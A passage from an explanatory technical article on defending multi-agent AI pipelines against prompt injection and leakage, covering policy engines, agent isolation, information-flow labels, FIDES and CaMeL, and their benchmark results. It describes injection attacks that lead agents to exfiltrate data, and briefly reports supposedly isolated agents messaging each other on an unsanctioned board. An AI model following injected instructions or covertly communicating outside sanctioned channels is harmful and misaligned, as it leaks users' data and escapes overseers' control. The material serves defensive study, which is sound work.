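In the example Shi and colleagues give, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Once the agent has looked up the account name, alice, the policy contains this rule:

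*Allow the Slack message tool when the recipient equals "alice". The message text may be anything.*

One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to send the inbox to a stranger. For every call the agent then makes, the engine takes the following steps:

1. It collects the rules for that tool and puts the ones that forbid before the ones that allow.
2. It substitutes the actual arguments into each rule's conditions.
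3. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

| Proposed call | Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Post the summary to alice on Slack | The recipient matches | Allowed |
| Email the inbox to a stranger | No rule allows the email tool | Blocked |
| Post the summary to another Slack user | The recipient does not match | Blocked |
| Post the whole inbox to alice on Slack | The recipient matches, and any text is acceptable | Allowed |

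The first two calls come from the example, and the other two follow from the same rule. The last call is harmless here because alice is the user. If the recipient were the clinic's scheduling agent, a rule that checked only the recipient would let the diagnosis through.

Nobody could write a policy in advance for every request, so Progent has a model draft one from the user's request and revise it as tool results come in. Because a tool result may contain an injection that affects the revision, Progent compares the calls allowed by the new policy, A(P′), with those allowed by the old one, A(P). It makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the revision adds no permissions and takes effect immediately. If the new policy allows any additional call, the revision needs approval. An injection can still affect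 the model's draft, but it can't add a permission without triggering a request for approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every policy expansion. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy was never revised, and zero with human review. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, though frequent requests can wear reviewers down. With Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, Progent cut the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

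Checking arguments blocked more attacks and preserved more useful work than the simpler defence of removing whole tools before the task began, because the attacker often wants a tool that the task needs. On the same benchmark, three detectors for injected instructions in tool results missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

On a second benchmark, ASB, attacks still succeeded 3.9% of the time, down from 70.3%. Most of the remaining successes involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. In these cases, the model had written the wrong tool into the policy, and the engine correctly enforced that policy.

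*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone is prepared to refuse a bad expansion, so the problem remains when approval is automatic, as in the main tests.

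Progent also stopped more than 95% of otherwise successful attacks on a pipeline with one coordinator and six specialist agents. But Shi and colleagues put a single policy around the whole system, which controlled its calls to outside tools and not what the agents told one another. That is a reasonable way to stop an attacker from sending data out, but it would not enforce the first row of the clinic's table. To do that, the clinic would have to make each handover a tool call with separate fields and give every agent its own policy. Shi and colleagues describe per-agent policies as an option but did not use them in this test.

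### Where the rules come from

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype that also has a model write the rules, but never shows that model untrusted data. The model receives the user's request and any other context the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names and colleagues' addresses. It then writes one policy for the task and gives each rule a reason that a person can check. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language of the same name, in which people write the rules but may ask a model for a draft. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. For example, a rule can make the software ask the user before an agent transfers money to someone outside the user's family.

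| | Who writes the rules | What they draw on | If no rule covers an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, with optional fixed rules from people | The request, then tool results | Blocked |
| Conseca | A model, once for each task | The request and trusted context | Blocked |
| AgentSpec | People, or a model whose draft they review | Risks known in advance | Allowed |

The last column matters most for a data-flow policy. The clinic forbids every flow that its table doesn't list, which suits Progent and Conseca. In AgentSpec, someone would have to anticipate each forbidden flow or write a catch-all rule. An AgentSpec rule can also respond by prompting the model to reconsider its own action, which makes that rule an instruction-based control.

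If the model that writes the policy never sees untrusted data, an injection can't change the policy, but the model has to guess what the task will require. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a request to do whatever a manager's email asks. The necessary actions depend on the email, which the policy writer can't read. Progent can add the missing permissions after the agent has read the email, but it then has to decide whether to approve them.

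Tsai and Bagdasarian's results are preliminary and come from tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Out of 20 office tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. A fixed policy that blocked every change to files or mail completed none. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails.

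AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe programs in a test of agents that write code. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for that test from detailed descriptions of its risks, so the result shows that AgentSpec's rule language can express such rules, not that people will think of them beforehand. When OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, drafted rules for household robots, 95.56% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. A model can therefore draft sensible rules and still leave gaps, and AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers.

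### What a tool call leaves out

A rule engine can compare a recipient with a list, but the text of a message doesn't show where its information came from. Suppose the intake agent requests an early appointment because it read in the restricted record that the patient must fast for a blood test. The request contains only a name and a preferred time, and the table permits both. To catch this, the engine would need information showing that the preferred time was derived from the restricted record.

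AgentSpec has the same problem when it checks code. One of its rules sends a program for human inspection if the program fetches a page from an unapproved website and also prints something. The rule doesn't check whether the printed text came from that page. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that data-flow analysis, which follows values through a program, would make the check more accurate. Some newer engines record where arguments come from. Zhou and Zhang describe one, ToolFence, whose rules specify which sources a sensitive argument may come from. To enforce such rules, the software must track how each value was derived as well as compare the call with a rule.

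A call also doesn't show what the tool does beyond its declared behavior. Suppose the clinic's calendar tool starts sending each entry to an outside analytics service. Its name and arguments stay the same, so the engine continues to allow calls that now disclose patients' names to another company. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool may send, the recipients and the changes it may make elsewhere. An engine could compare the contract with the policy before each call. But a contract that omits an effect would leave the same gap, and someone would have to review the contract whenever the tool changed.

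Checks can also run at a lower level than the tool call. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts the web requests a browser makes, and AgentBound, which confines the programs that run the tools. Controls like these can stop traffic that never appears in a tool call. But they must interpret low-level requests, and a request to the analytics company may look much like any other.

### How a precise permission becomes a general one

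A correct policy can lose its restrictions before it reaches the software that enforces it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the summary and the recipient. The system then issues the agent a credential for the mail service that only grants permission to send mail. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential and delivers the message. Every component works as designed, but the mail service can't enforce the restriction to Alice because the credential doesn't include it.

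Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as a condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy that the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that the system uses to implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects that those controls allow. The function α restates these effects in the policy's terms, such as who receives what, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The condition requires every effect that the controls allow to lie within the approved policy. The mail credential allows a message to Bob and the policy doesn't, so the condition fails even if the agent never sends one. Controls that block too much still satisfy the condition, but they also prevent useful work.

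Software can check the condition automatically only under demanding assumptions. The policy and the tool descriptions must use a logic simple enough for a program to decide, the translation α must cover everything a call could reach, and no effect may bypass the controls. Progent's solver establishes only that a new policy allows no more tool calls than the old one, not that the effects of those calls stay within what the user approved.

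Errors can also enter when the policy is written, because a rule may not match its stated reason. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, the stated reason is that recipients must be on the list of work contacts, but the rule only checks for the company's domain in the address. A reviewer who read only the reason would approve a broader permission than the one described. Conseca relies on experts to notice such mismatches.

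Restrictions can be lost at more points in a pipeline, because each agent may hold its own credentials. The clinic's table lets the notification agent send a patient only their own name and appointment time. But if the clinic gives that agent an ordinary account with a text-message provider, the provider will accept any text to any number. The clinic must either get a narrower credential, if the provider offers one, or keep the credential away from the agent and check each message itself before passing it to the provider.

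## What does separating agents guarantee?

An agent can't disclose a diagnosis it never received, even if it misjudges a request or follows instructions in a referral letter. Separation relies on this by using code outside the models to limit what each agent can read, call and contact. Each limit gives a definite guarantee as long as an assumption about the rest of the system is true.

| Boundary | Guarantee, whatever the models output | Assumption |
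|---|---|---|
| The database returns only records the current user may see | No agent gets another patient's record from that database | Software, not a model, tells the database who the user is, and no other copy is within reach |
| Each agent has its own tools and credentials | An agent can't make a call that its credentials don't permit | The credentials are as narrow as the policy, and no other agent makes the call for it |
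| Two agents have no link | Neither can message the other directly | No third agent, file or service carries information between them |
| The network blocks outside connections | No agent can send data straight to an unlisted address | The listed destinations don't pass the data on |
| Only fixed fields cross | The recipient gets one of a known set of values | No field holds free text, and something limits the number of messages |

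Filtering at the database closes a gap in the clinic's policy, which doesn't specify whose name the intake agent may pass on. If the database returns only the record of the patient who has logged in, the agent has no other patient's name to send. A developer can easily lose this guarantee by giving the agent a single account that can open every record and relying on an instruction in the prompt to limit it to the right patient.

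Giving each agent only the access its job requires is an old security principle called least privilege. The clinic's scheduling agent would have access only to the calendar, but it could still ask the intake agent to look something up. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) uses the security term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into misusing its authority by a program with fewer rights. The intake agent could become a confused deputy, so the pipeline needs to limit what the intake agent can send back as well as which tools the scheduling agent can use.

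Removing the link between two agents may not stop data from passing between them through a third. If the clinic cut the link between the intake and scheduling agents, the diagnosis could still go to the insurance agent, which needs it, and from there to the scheduling agent. The scheduling agent has to know whether the insurer will pay, so the clinic can't cut its link to the insurance agent and can only restrict what data crosses it.

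An agent that is blocked from opening outside connections can still send data out through the user's device if it can put images or links in its answer. A web address can contain data, and a browser contacts an image's address as soon as it displays the image. Willison's remedy is to allow links and images only from approved sites.

### Three capabilities that should not meet

An outside attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads text the attacker can write, has access to private data, and can send data out. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people who combine tools from different sources can stay safe only by never putting all three capabilities together. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which this kind of theft was possible, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors usually fixed the problem by stopping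 the agent from sending data out.

Under a similar design rule, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally (wording reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, 2025). The inclusion of state changes matters to the clinic because a hostile letter that made an agent cancel appointments would do harm without sending anything out. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

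Checking each agent's list of tools isn't enough in a pipeline, because an agent can also gain a capability through the messages it receives. The clinic's insurance agent handles private data and contacts the insurer. It never opens uploaded letters, but it takes messages from the intake agent, which does. Willison warns that a model's output can pass on an injection from text the model has read, so the insurance agent is also exposed to untrusted content and has all three capabilities.

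The clinic could split the intake agent into a letter reader that has no access to records and a coordinator that never sees a letter's text. This would help against theft but not against oversharing, because an agent can overshare whenever it has private data and someone to send it to.

### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

The insurance agent has to communicate with the insurer's system, an outside party that may request more information than it needs, perhaps with a persuasive reason. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which no such reason can affect what information is available for the agent to disclose.

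One model, the minimiser, receives the user's task and the full record, but nothing from the outsider. It selects the fields the task requires. A separate model receives only those fields and talks to the outsider. If the outsider asks for anything else, the request goes to the user, who can approve that one item.

The answer to a question q is then

A(q, t, M(t, U))

where t is the task, U is the full record, M is the minimiser and A is the model that talks to the outsider. The outsider writes q, which A receives but M doesn't. The most that a deceptive question can extract is M(t, U), the fields already chosen.

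At the clinic, the minimiser would see that the task is to check cover for a visit and would pass only the name, insurance number and diagnosis to the insurance agent. An insurer that claimed to need the full history for a fraud check would get at most those three fields, because the insurance agent has no other patient data.

This guarantee holds only if both t and U are trustworthy. If the clinic files the uploaded referral letter in the patient's record, the minimiser reads the letter, so the letter's author can influence what the minimiser selects.

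The minimiser is also a model and can choose badly. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested AirGapAgent on invented profiles with 26 personal details each, using models from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are out of date. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4% of the details it should have withheld, but only 45.2% when the outsider invented a justification for asking. AirGapAgent withheld 97.2% without the invented justification and 96.7% with it, but it shared only 88.7% of the details the task required, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent.

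With GPT-4, AirGapAgent withheld only 86.8% of the details it should have withheld under attack. The test counted a detail as leaked only if the minimiser had passed it on, so the other 13.2% were details that GPT-4 had wrongly selected. Without an attack, the share withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6% when the minimiser received only the general area, such as health care, instead of the specific errand. The clinic's errands are few and fixed, so ordinary code that reads the policy table could replace the minimiser.

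### Putting a hub between agents

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, isolate a whole set of apps from one another. Each app runs in its own process, a "spoke", with its own model and memory. Spokes exchange messages only through a central hub, and at both ends ordinary software, called an operator, sends and receives them. If the clinic's agents were spokes, the scheduling agent would find out whether the insurer covers a visit in these steps:

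1. The scheduling agent's model decides that it needs a cover check, and its operator asks the hub for one.
2. The hub finds an agent that can do the check and returns the required format for the request and the reply, without naming that agent.
3. The scheduling agent fills in the request, and the hub asks the user for permission to forward it.
4. The insurance agent's operator checks the format, and the agent then contacts the insurer.
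5. The reply, "covered" or "not covered", returns through the hub with the user's permission.

The operators drop any message that doesn't fit the format. This works well for dates and numbers, which software can check. For free text, IsolateGPT depends on a person noticing that something is wrong.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version whose apps all shared one space, both using GPT-4. In the shared version, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a request for the user's permission, always with a warning. The result doesn't show how many users would refuse, and Willison expects people to get used to clicking "OK" as fast as they can.

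The hub also prevented a leak that involved no attacker. A user told a health app about recent heart surgery and asthma, then asked a travel app to book a flight. The travel app's description called for any personal information already on record. The shared version gave it the medical history, whereas IsolateGPT asked the user for permission, and the user declined.

Isolation doesn't protect an app from the content it reads. A hostile letter could still take over the clinic's letter reader, and the hub would only limit how far the damage spread. The hub keeps a record of the user's interactions with every app, so a mistake there exposes more than a mistake in any one spoke.

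### A planner that never reads the letter

Willison's dual-LLM pattern addresses the problem inside a single agent. It uses two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. One model, the planner, chooses actions but never sees untrusted text. The other, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but has no tools. The controller moves text between them under variable names, so the planner can refer to a letter without reading it.

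Suppose a patient uploads a referral letter and asks the clinic to attach a summary of it to their appointment.

| Step | What the planner sees | What the quarantined model sees |
|---|---|---|
| The patient makes the request | The request | Nothing |
| The controller fetches the letter and stores it as LETTER | The name LETTER | Nothing |
| The planner orders a summary of LETTER | The name LETTER | The letter's text |
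| The controller stores the result as SUMMARY | The name SUMMARY | Nothing new |
| The planner orders the controller to attach SUMMARY to the appointment | The name SUMMARY | Nothing new |

If the letter contains an injection, the quarantined model may follow it and write a false or hostile summary. But that model can't call a tool, and the planner never receives the summary, so the letter can't add a step to the plan.

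Sometimes the planner needs to know what a letter contains, for instance to book the right department. Willison allows one exception for this, in which the quarantined model chooses an answer from a fixed list and the controller checks that the answer is on the list before passing it to the planner. A misleading letter could then send the patient to the wrong department but couldn't do anything else through that answer.

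The pattern protects the choice of steps better than the values used in them. If the planner emails a document to whatever address the quarantined model finds in a letter, the letter's author chooses the recipient. Willison explains that CaMeL, a later Google DeepMind system that builds on the pattern, also checks where each piece of data may go. Willison, who proposed the original pattern, called it "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection.

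### How much fits through a narrow channel

The fixed list works because it leaves the sender little choice. If each message must be one of N values, one message can carry at most log₂ N bits of information, and k messages at most k × log₂ N.

| Message | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Covered or not covered | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 16 departments | 16 | 4 bits |
| 200 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000²⁰⁰ | About 3,300 bits |

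Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model writes. Ordinary prose carries far less information than the maximum because much of it is predictable. Still, 3,300 bits can hold about 400 characters in a standard encoding, enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis.

The clinic can apply this to the patient who can't come on Tuesdays because of dialysis by replacing the free-text box for preferred times with checkboxes for ten half-days. The scheduling agent then receives at most 10 bits, which show that Tuesday is unavailable, but the form has no place for the reason.

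The information revealed by repeated messages adds up, so the software has to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers. If the scheduling agent could ask the insurance agent unlimited yes/no questions about a patient, ten well-chosen ones could identify one diagnosis from a list of 1,000, because ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. The formula counts only the values sent, but the timing of a message can also reveal information.

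A channel limited to a few bits can still cause serious harm. Suppose the quarantined model reads a letter and outputs one bit to indicate whether the patient has approved the release of their record to a given address. The controller can check that the output is a valid yes or no. But if the letter falsely states that the patient approved and the model outputs yes, the software sends the whole record through another channel. The narrow channel worked as designed, but the system should not have relied on the letter to establish permission.

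Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that may influence a decision and a source with the authority to make it. A letter may supply facts for a report, but it can't serve as approval for a further disclosure. The clinic can use a letter to suggest a department, since an error would waste an appointment. Approval to release a record should come from the patient's login or a member of staff.

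### Four boundary measures in one test

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how much such boundaries reduce prompt injection in a pipeline of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tested 14 types of attack with 50 texts each. When instructions were the only protection, 31.2% of attacks succeeded. With four added measures, the reported rate was 4.2%.

Two of the measures are architectural. A gateway limits each agent to the tools for its role. Cryptographic signatures, together with a record of who contributed to each message, let an agent reject messages that don't come from another agent in the pipeline. The other two measures are largely statistical. A sanitiser checks the structure and length of messages with fixed rules, but uses a trained classifier to spot instructions. An anomaly detector looks for unusual communication patterns.

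| Protection | Attacks in user input | Attacks in tool results | Attacks between agents | Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Scoped tools added | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Signatures added | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitiser added | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Anomaly detector added | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four added | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

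In the test, the gateway blocked every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. This should hold for any model, because the gateway itself rejects the call. But most of the successful attacks didn't need a forbidden tool. With only the gateway added, the average success rate across the 14 attack types was still about 26%.

The effect of signatures is harder to explain. A signature shows which agent sent a message, but an agent taken over by a hostile document still signs its messages. Some of the attacks between agents worked this way, so detecting forged signatures can't account for all of the fall from 31% to 2.8%. The record of contributors may have helped, but Paul and Nandy didn't test it separately.

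The 4.2% is a weak basis for predicting how another pipeline would perform. It doesn't quite match the other results, since averaging the last row the same way as the first gives 3.2%. All three models in the test were from 2024. Paul and Nandy refined their attack texts to get past the agents' written instructions, not past the new measures. They also tested the measures only one at a time or all together, so it is unclear how much protection would remain if an attacker learned to evade both the classifier and the anomaly detector.

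### Agents that are separate only on the diagram

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board during an evaluation that July. In an ordinary pipeline, shared memory, logs, caches or outside services can connect agents without anyone intending it.

A cache keeps copies of recent results to save time. Suppose the clinic caches each exchange with the insurer under the patient's name. The insurance agent's enquiry puts the diagnosis in the cache, and when the scheduling agent looks up the same patient, it receives the whole entry. The patient database would have refused that request, but the lookup never reaches the database. Zhou and Zhang note that a cached result can also outlast the permission to read its source, so a patient's data may still be readable in the cache after the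 patient withdraws consent.

Logs cause a similar problem when the pipeline grows. If the clinic adds a support agent to investigate failed bookings, that agent needs the logs, which contain the intake agent's full messages. Once the scheduling agent can ask the support agent why a booking failed, it has a route to the diagnosis that didn't exist when the clinic designed the boundary.

Real attacks have used routes that a diagram of messages between agents would leave out. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse 11 cases, including one that involved ChatGPT's long-term memory and one that involved network ports exposed by the coding agent Devin. They found an unsafe flow of information in most of the cases but a breach of least privilege in fewer than half. Narrowing each agent's permissions would therefore have left many of these attacks possible.

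To check whether two agents are really separate, the clinic has to list every store and service that each agent can read from or write to, and add them to the diagram. If any chain of arrows leads from the patient record to the scheduling agent, the clinic must remove one link in the chain or restrict it to fixed fields. It has to repeat the check whenever someone adds a tool.

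## How can restrictions travel with the data?

The insurance agent needs the diagnosis and a link to the scheduling agent, so the clinic needs a control that lets the insurance agent use the diagnosis but share it only with the insurer.

Information-flow control (IFC) attaches a label to each piece of data at its source, recording how secret or trustworthy the data is. Software copies the label onto everything computed from the data and checks it at every sink, a point where data leaves or takes effect, such as an outgoing email or a calendar entry. The software keeps the labels separate from the text that the models write, where the models can't access them, so a label remains even if a model's summary for the next agent leaves out a warning that a fact is confidential.

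### How labels combine

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) arranged labels in a lattice, a set with an order and a rule for combining its members. In this order, ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data labelled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labelled ℓ₂. The join of two labels, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A value computed from two inputs gets the join of their labels, so combining a public fact with a secret one gives a secret result.

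A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the join of two such lists as their intersection, because only someone cleared for both inputs may see the result:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies this to an office inbox. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya that previews the quarterly sales, and another from Marco, who is curious about them. The permitted readers of anything the agent then writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco}, which leaves only Alex. The agent therefore can't reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into the first email, the agent could send the reply.

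Reader lists can also show which patient the data is about, which the clinic's table leaves out. If each patient's record lists only that patient and the clinic's agents as readers, an agent that has read two patients' records can't send the result to either patient.

Trust labels track who may have influenced a value. A value computed from two others gets the union of their lists of possible writers. With only two levels of trust, a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

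Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, combine the two classic rules for using these labels into one condition. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s)

where C is the secrecy label and I is the trust label, ordered from untrusted up to trusted. The first half is the Bell–LaPadula rule, which lets data go only to a destination cleared for data at least that secret. The second half is the Biba rule, under which a destination accepts only data at least as trustworthy as it requires. Costa and colleagues put untrusted at the top of the order instead, so that one join handles both secrecy and trust. Both conventions block the same flows.

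### One record, three agents

Suppose the clinic's labels cover five recipients: the intake agent, the insurance agent, the insurer, the scheduling agent and the calendar. All five may receive the patient's name and preferred times, but only the first three may receive the diagnosis. The clinic trusts its own database and treats anything from outside, including the insurer's replies, as untrusted.

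| Step | Who may receive the result | Trusted? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake agent reads the name and preferred times | All five | Yes | No check needed |
| 2. Intake agent sends them to the scheduling agent | All five | Yes | Allowed |
| 3. Intake agent reads the diagnosis | Intake agent, insurance agent, insurer | Yes | No check needed |
| 4. Intake agent sends the name and diagnosis to the insurance agent | The same three | Yes | Allowed |
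| 5. Insurance agent sends them to the insurer | The same three | Yes | Allowed |
| 6. Insurer replies "covered" | The same three | No | No check needed |
| 7. Insurance agent passes the reply to the scheduling agent | The same three | No | Blocked |

The reply in step 6 doesn't mention the diagnosis, but the insurer based the reply on a request that did, so the reply inherits the restriction. The clinic's table permits this flow, so the clinic has to write an exception to the inherited restriction. If the reply is exactly "covered" or "not covered", the exception lets all five receive it and lets the scheduling agent act on it. The first permission is declassification, the authorised relaxation of a secrecy label, and the second is endorsement, the authorised acceptance of untrusted data.

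With the exception in place, step 7 succeeds, and the scheduling agent can write the appointment into the calendar. The agent's decision to keep the slot depends on the insurer's answer, so the calendar has to be a permitted recipient of that answer, even though the clinic's table doesn't list the answer as a calendar field. A separate check on the calendar entry's fields has to keep the answer itself out.

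### Why a language model is hard to track

The order of the steps matters. If the intake agent had read the diagnosis before writing to the scheduling agent, the software would have blocked step 2, even though the message would have contained the same name and times.

An ordinary program's code shows which inputs each result depends on. If a program adds a start time and a duration, software can give the sum the labels of those two values and ignore everything else in memory. A language model computes its output from its whole context. Any token it has read may affect any token it writes, and the output doesn't show which ones did. The safe default is to give the output the join of everything the model read:

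ℓ(output) = ℓ(m₁) ⊔ ℓ(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ)

where m₁ to mₙ are the messages in the context.

This default blocks the request for an early slot that depended on a fasting blood test, because the request carries the restricted record's label. It also blocks the request if the patient simply likes mornings, because everything an agent writes after reading one restricted value is restricted. Labels can spread this way until they block useful work, a problem called label creep.

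### FIDES: keep restricted values out of the planner's sight

Costa and colleagues built FIDES around a planner that reads restricted data only when it has to. Like the dual-LLM pattern, FIDES pairs the planner with a quarantined model that has no tools. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the planner's context. If a field would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the other fields directly.

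The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. It can also query the quarantined model about the variable's contents, and FIDES puts the answer in a new variable. The planner can inspect a variable if it needs to read the contents, but the variable's label then joins the context's label.

When the planner asks a question, it also specifies the form of the answer. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating tokens that don't fit a given format, makes the quarantined model comply. FIDES then records the form as part of the label, which becomes a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the usual security label and μ is the form. Forms have an order too, based on how much information they can carry:

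yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy can therefore let an untrusted yes or no influence an action while refusing untrusted free text.

Suppose a patient asks the clinic to book the earliest slot if their referral letter says the case is urgent.

1. The planner fetches the letter. The clinic's own system recorded the upload date, so the date is trusted and stays visible. The text is untrusted, so FIDES stores it as LETTER.
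2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether LETTER describes the case as urgent, and requests a yes/no answer. FIDES stores the answer as URGENT, with the label "untrusted, yes/no".
3. The planner inspects URGENT and finds "yes". Its context now carries that label.
4. The planner calls the booking tool. The policy engine checks the label, finds that the clinic accepts an untrusted yes or no for bookings, and allows the call.

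If the planner had inspected LETTER, untrusted free text would have entered its context and the engine would have refused the booking. Even with the yes/no answer, the letter's author can lie about the urgency.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies for the engine. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and the values it uses are trusted. The second allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. The second policy alone wouldn't stop an injection from changing what the agent does, but it would limit what the agent could leak.

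Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee called explicit secrecy. For any given sequence of tool calls, changing the secret data can't change what those calls write to places an outsider can see. The guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of calls.

### How well FIDES did on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent with no label checks. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its checks switched off, because the planner could still inspect a hostile text and then act on it. No attack succeeded with the checks on.

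AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successful attacks on the full system. Costa and colleagues examined the disputed cases by hand and rejected them as successes. In some, the engine had blocked the call but the benchmark counted it anyway. The others were actions the policy allowed or changes to the wording of an answer.

The share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the benchmark's four settings, was as follows.

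| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks switched off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The second row shows the loss from the safe default when an agent reads everything directly. Hiding values in variables recovered part of that loss, and o1 recovered more than GPT-4o because it was better at working with variables. The paper's introduction gives the loss from variables alone as only 6.3 percentage points, but that figure is for o1. GPT-4o lost 23.7 points. Both models are from 2024, and a current model would probably handle variables better.

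The perfect security score warrants more caution. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabelled field. A real clinic doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Costa and colleagues also left constrained decoding out of the test, so the score doesn't cover the yes/no answers in the letter example.

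For most actions, the tested policy checked whether the decision to call a tool was trusted but ignored the labels of the values passed to the tool. A payment could therefore go to an account number taken from an untrusted invoice. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, also checks the label of every value. On AgentDojo, it reduced successful attacks to zero, but turning on the label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many ordinary tasks need to act on outside data.

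Trusted data doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o guessed that a payment was suspicious from its large amount, without reading its untrusted description, and changed the password. The engine allowed this because the planner had read only trusted fields.

### CaMeL: write the whole program first

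FIDES's planner chooses each step after receiving the result of the last one. In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025), the planner instead writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool runs, and an interpreter executes it. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls for it, but the planner never receives the results. Untrusted data therefore can't add steps to the plan, a property called control-flow integrity.

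The program's code also shows which variables go into each tool call, so the interpreter can track each value separately instead of giving everything the label of one large context. According to Girrens and Wang, CaMeL attaches metadata called capabilities to each value, recording where the value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these capabilities against that tool's own policy.

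Suppose a patient asks the clinic to send their test results to the doctor who wrote the referral letter. The planner might write a four-line program.

| Line of the program | Where the value came from | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the uploaded letter | The letter's author | The patient and the clinic |
| Have the quarantined model find the doctor's email address in it | The letter's author | The patient and the clinic |
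| Fetch the test results | The clinic's database | The patient and doctors in the clinic's directory |
| Email the results to that address | Both of the above | Depends on the email tool's policy |

Even when the plan is fixed, an attacker can redirect the results by putting their own address in the letter. The email tool's policy can prevent this by requiring the recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment. The interpreter looks up the attacker's address, doesn't find it in the directory, and blocks the email.

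The clinic could choose a stricter policy that requires the address itself to come from a trusted source, but this would also block a genuine doctor's address, because the program found it in the letter. Tool-specific policies like these can express more than a comparison of two labels, but Girrens and Wang point out that the guarantee then depends on someone writing every policy correctly.

Labels also have to last between requests if the pipeline has a memory. SPA stores each result with its label and shows a later planner only a description of what the result is. When the later program retrieves the value, it keeps its original label, so a referral letter saved on Monday is still untrusted when another request uses it on Tuesday. Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo to sequences of requests, including attacks that lie dormant in stored data, and 0.2% of the attacks succeeded against SPA.

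### RTBAS: label only what the model needed

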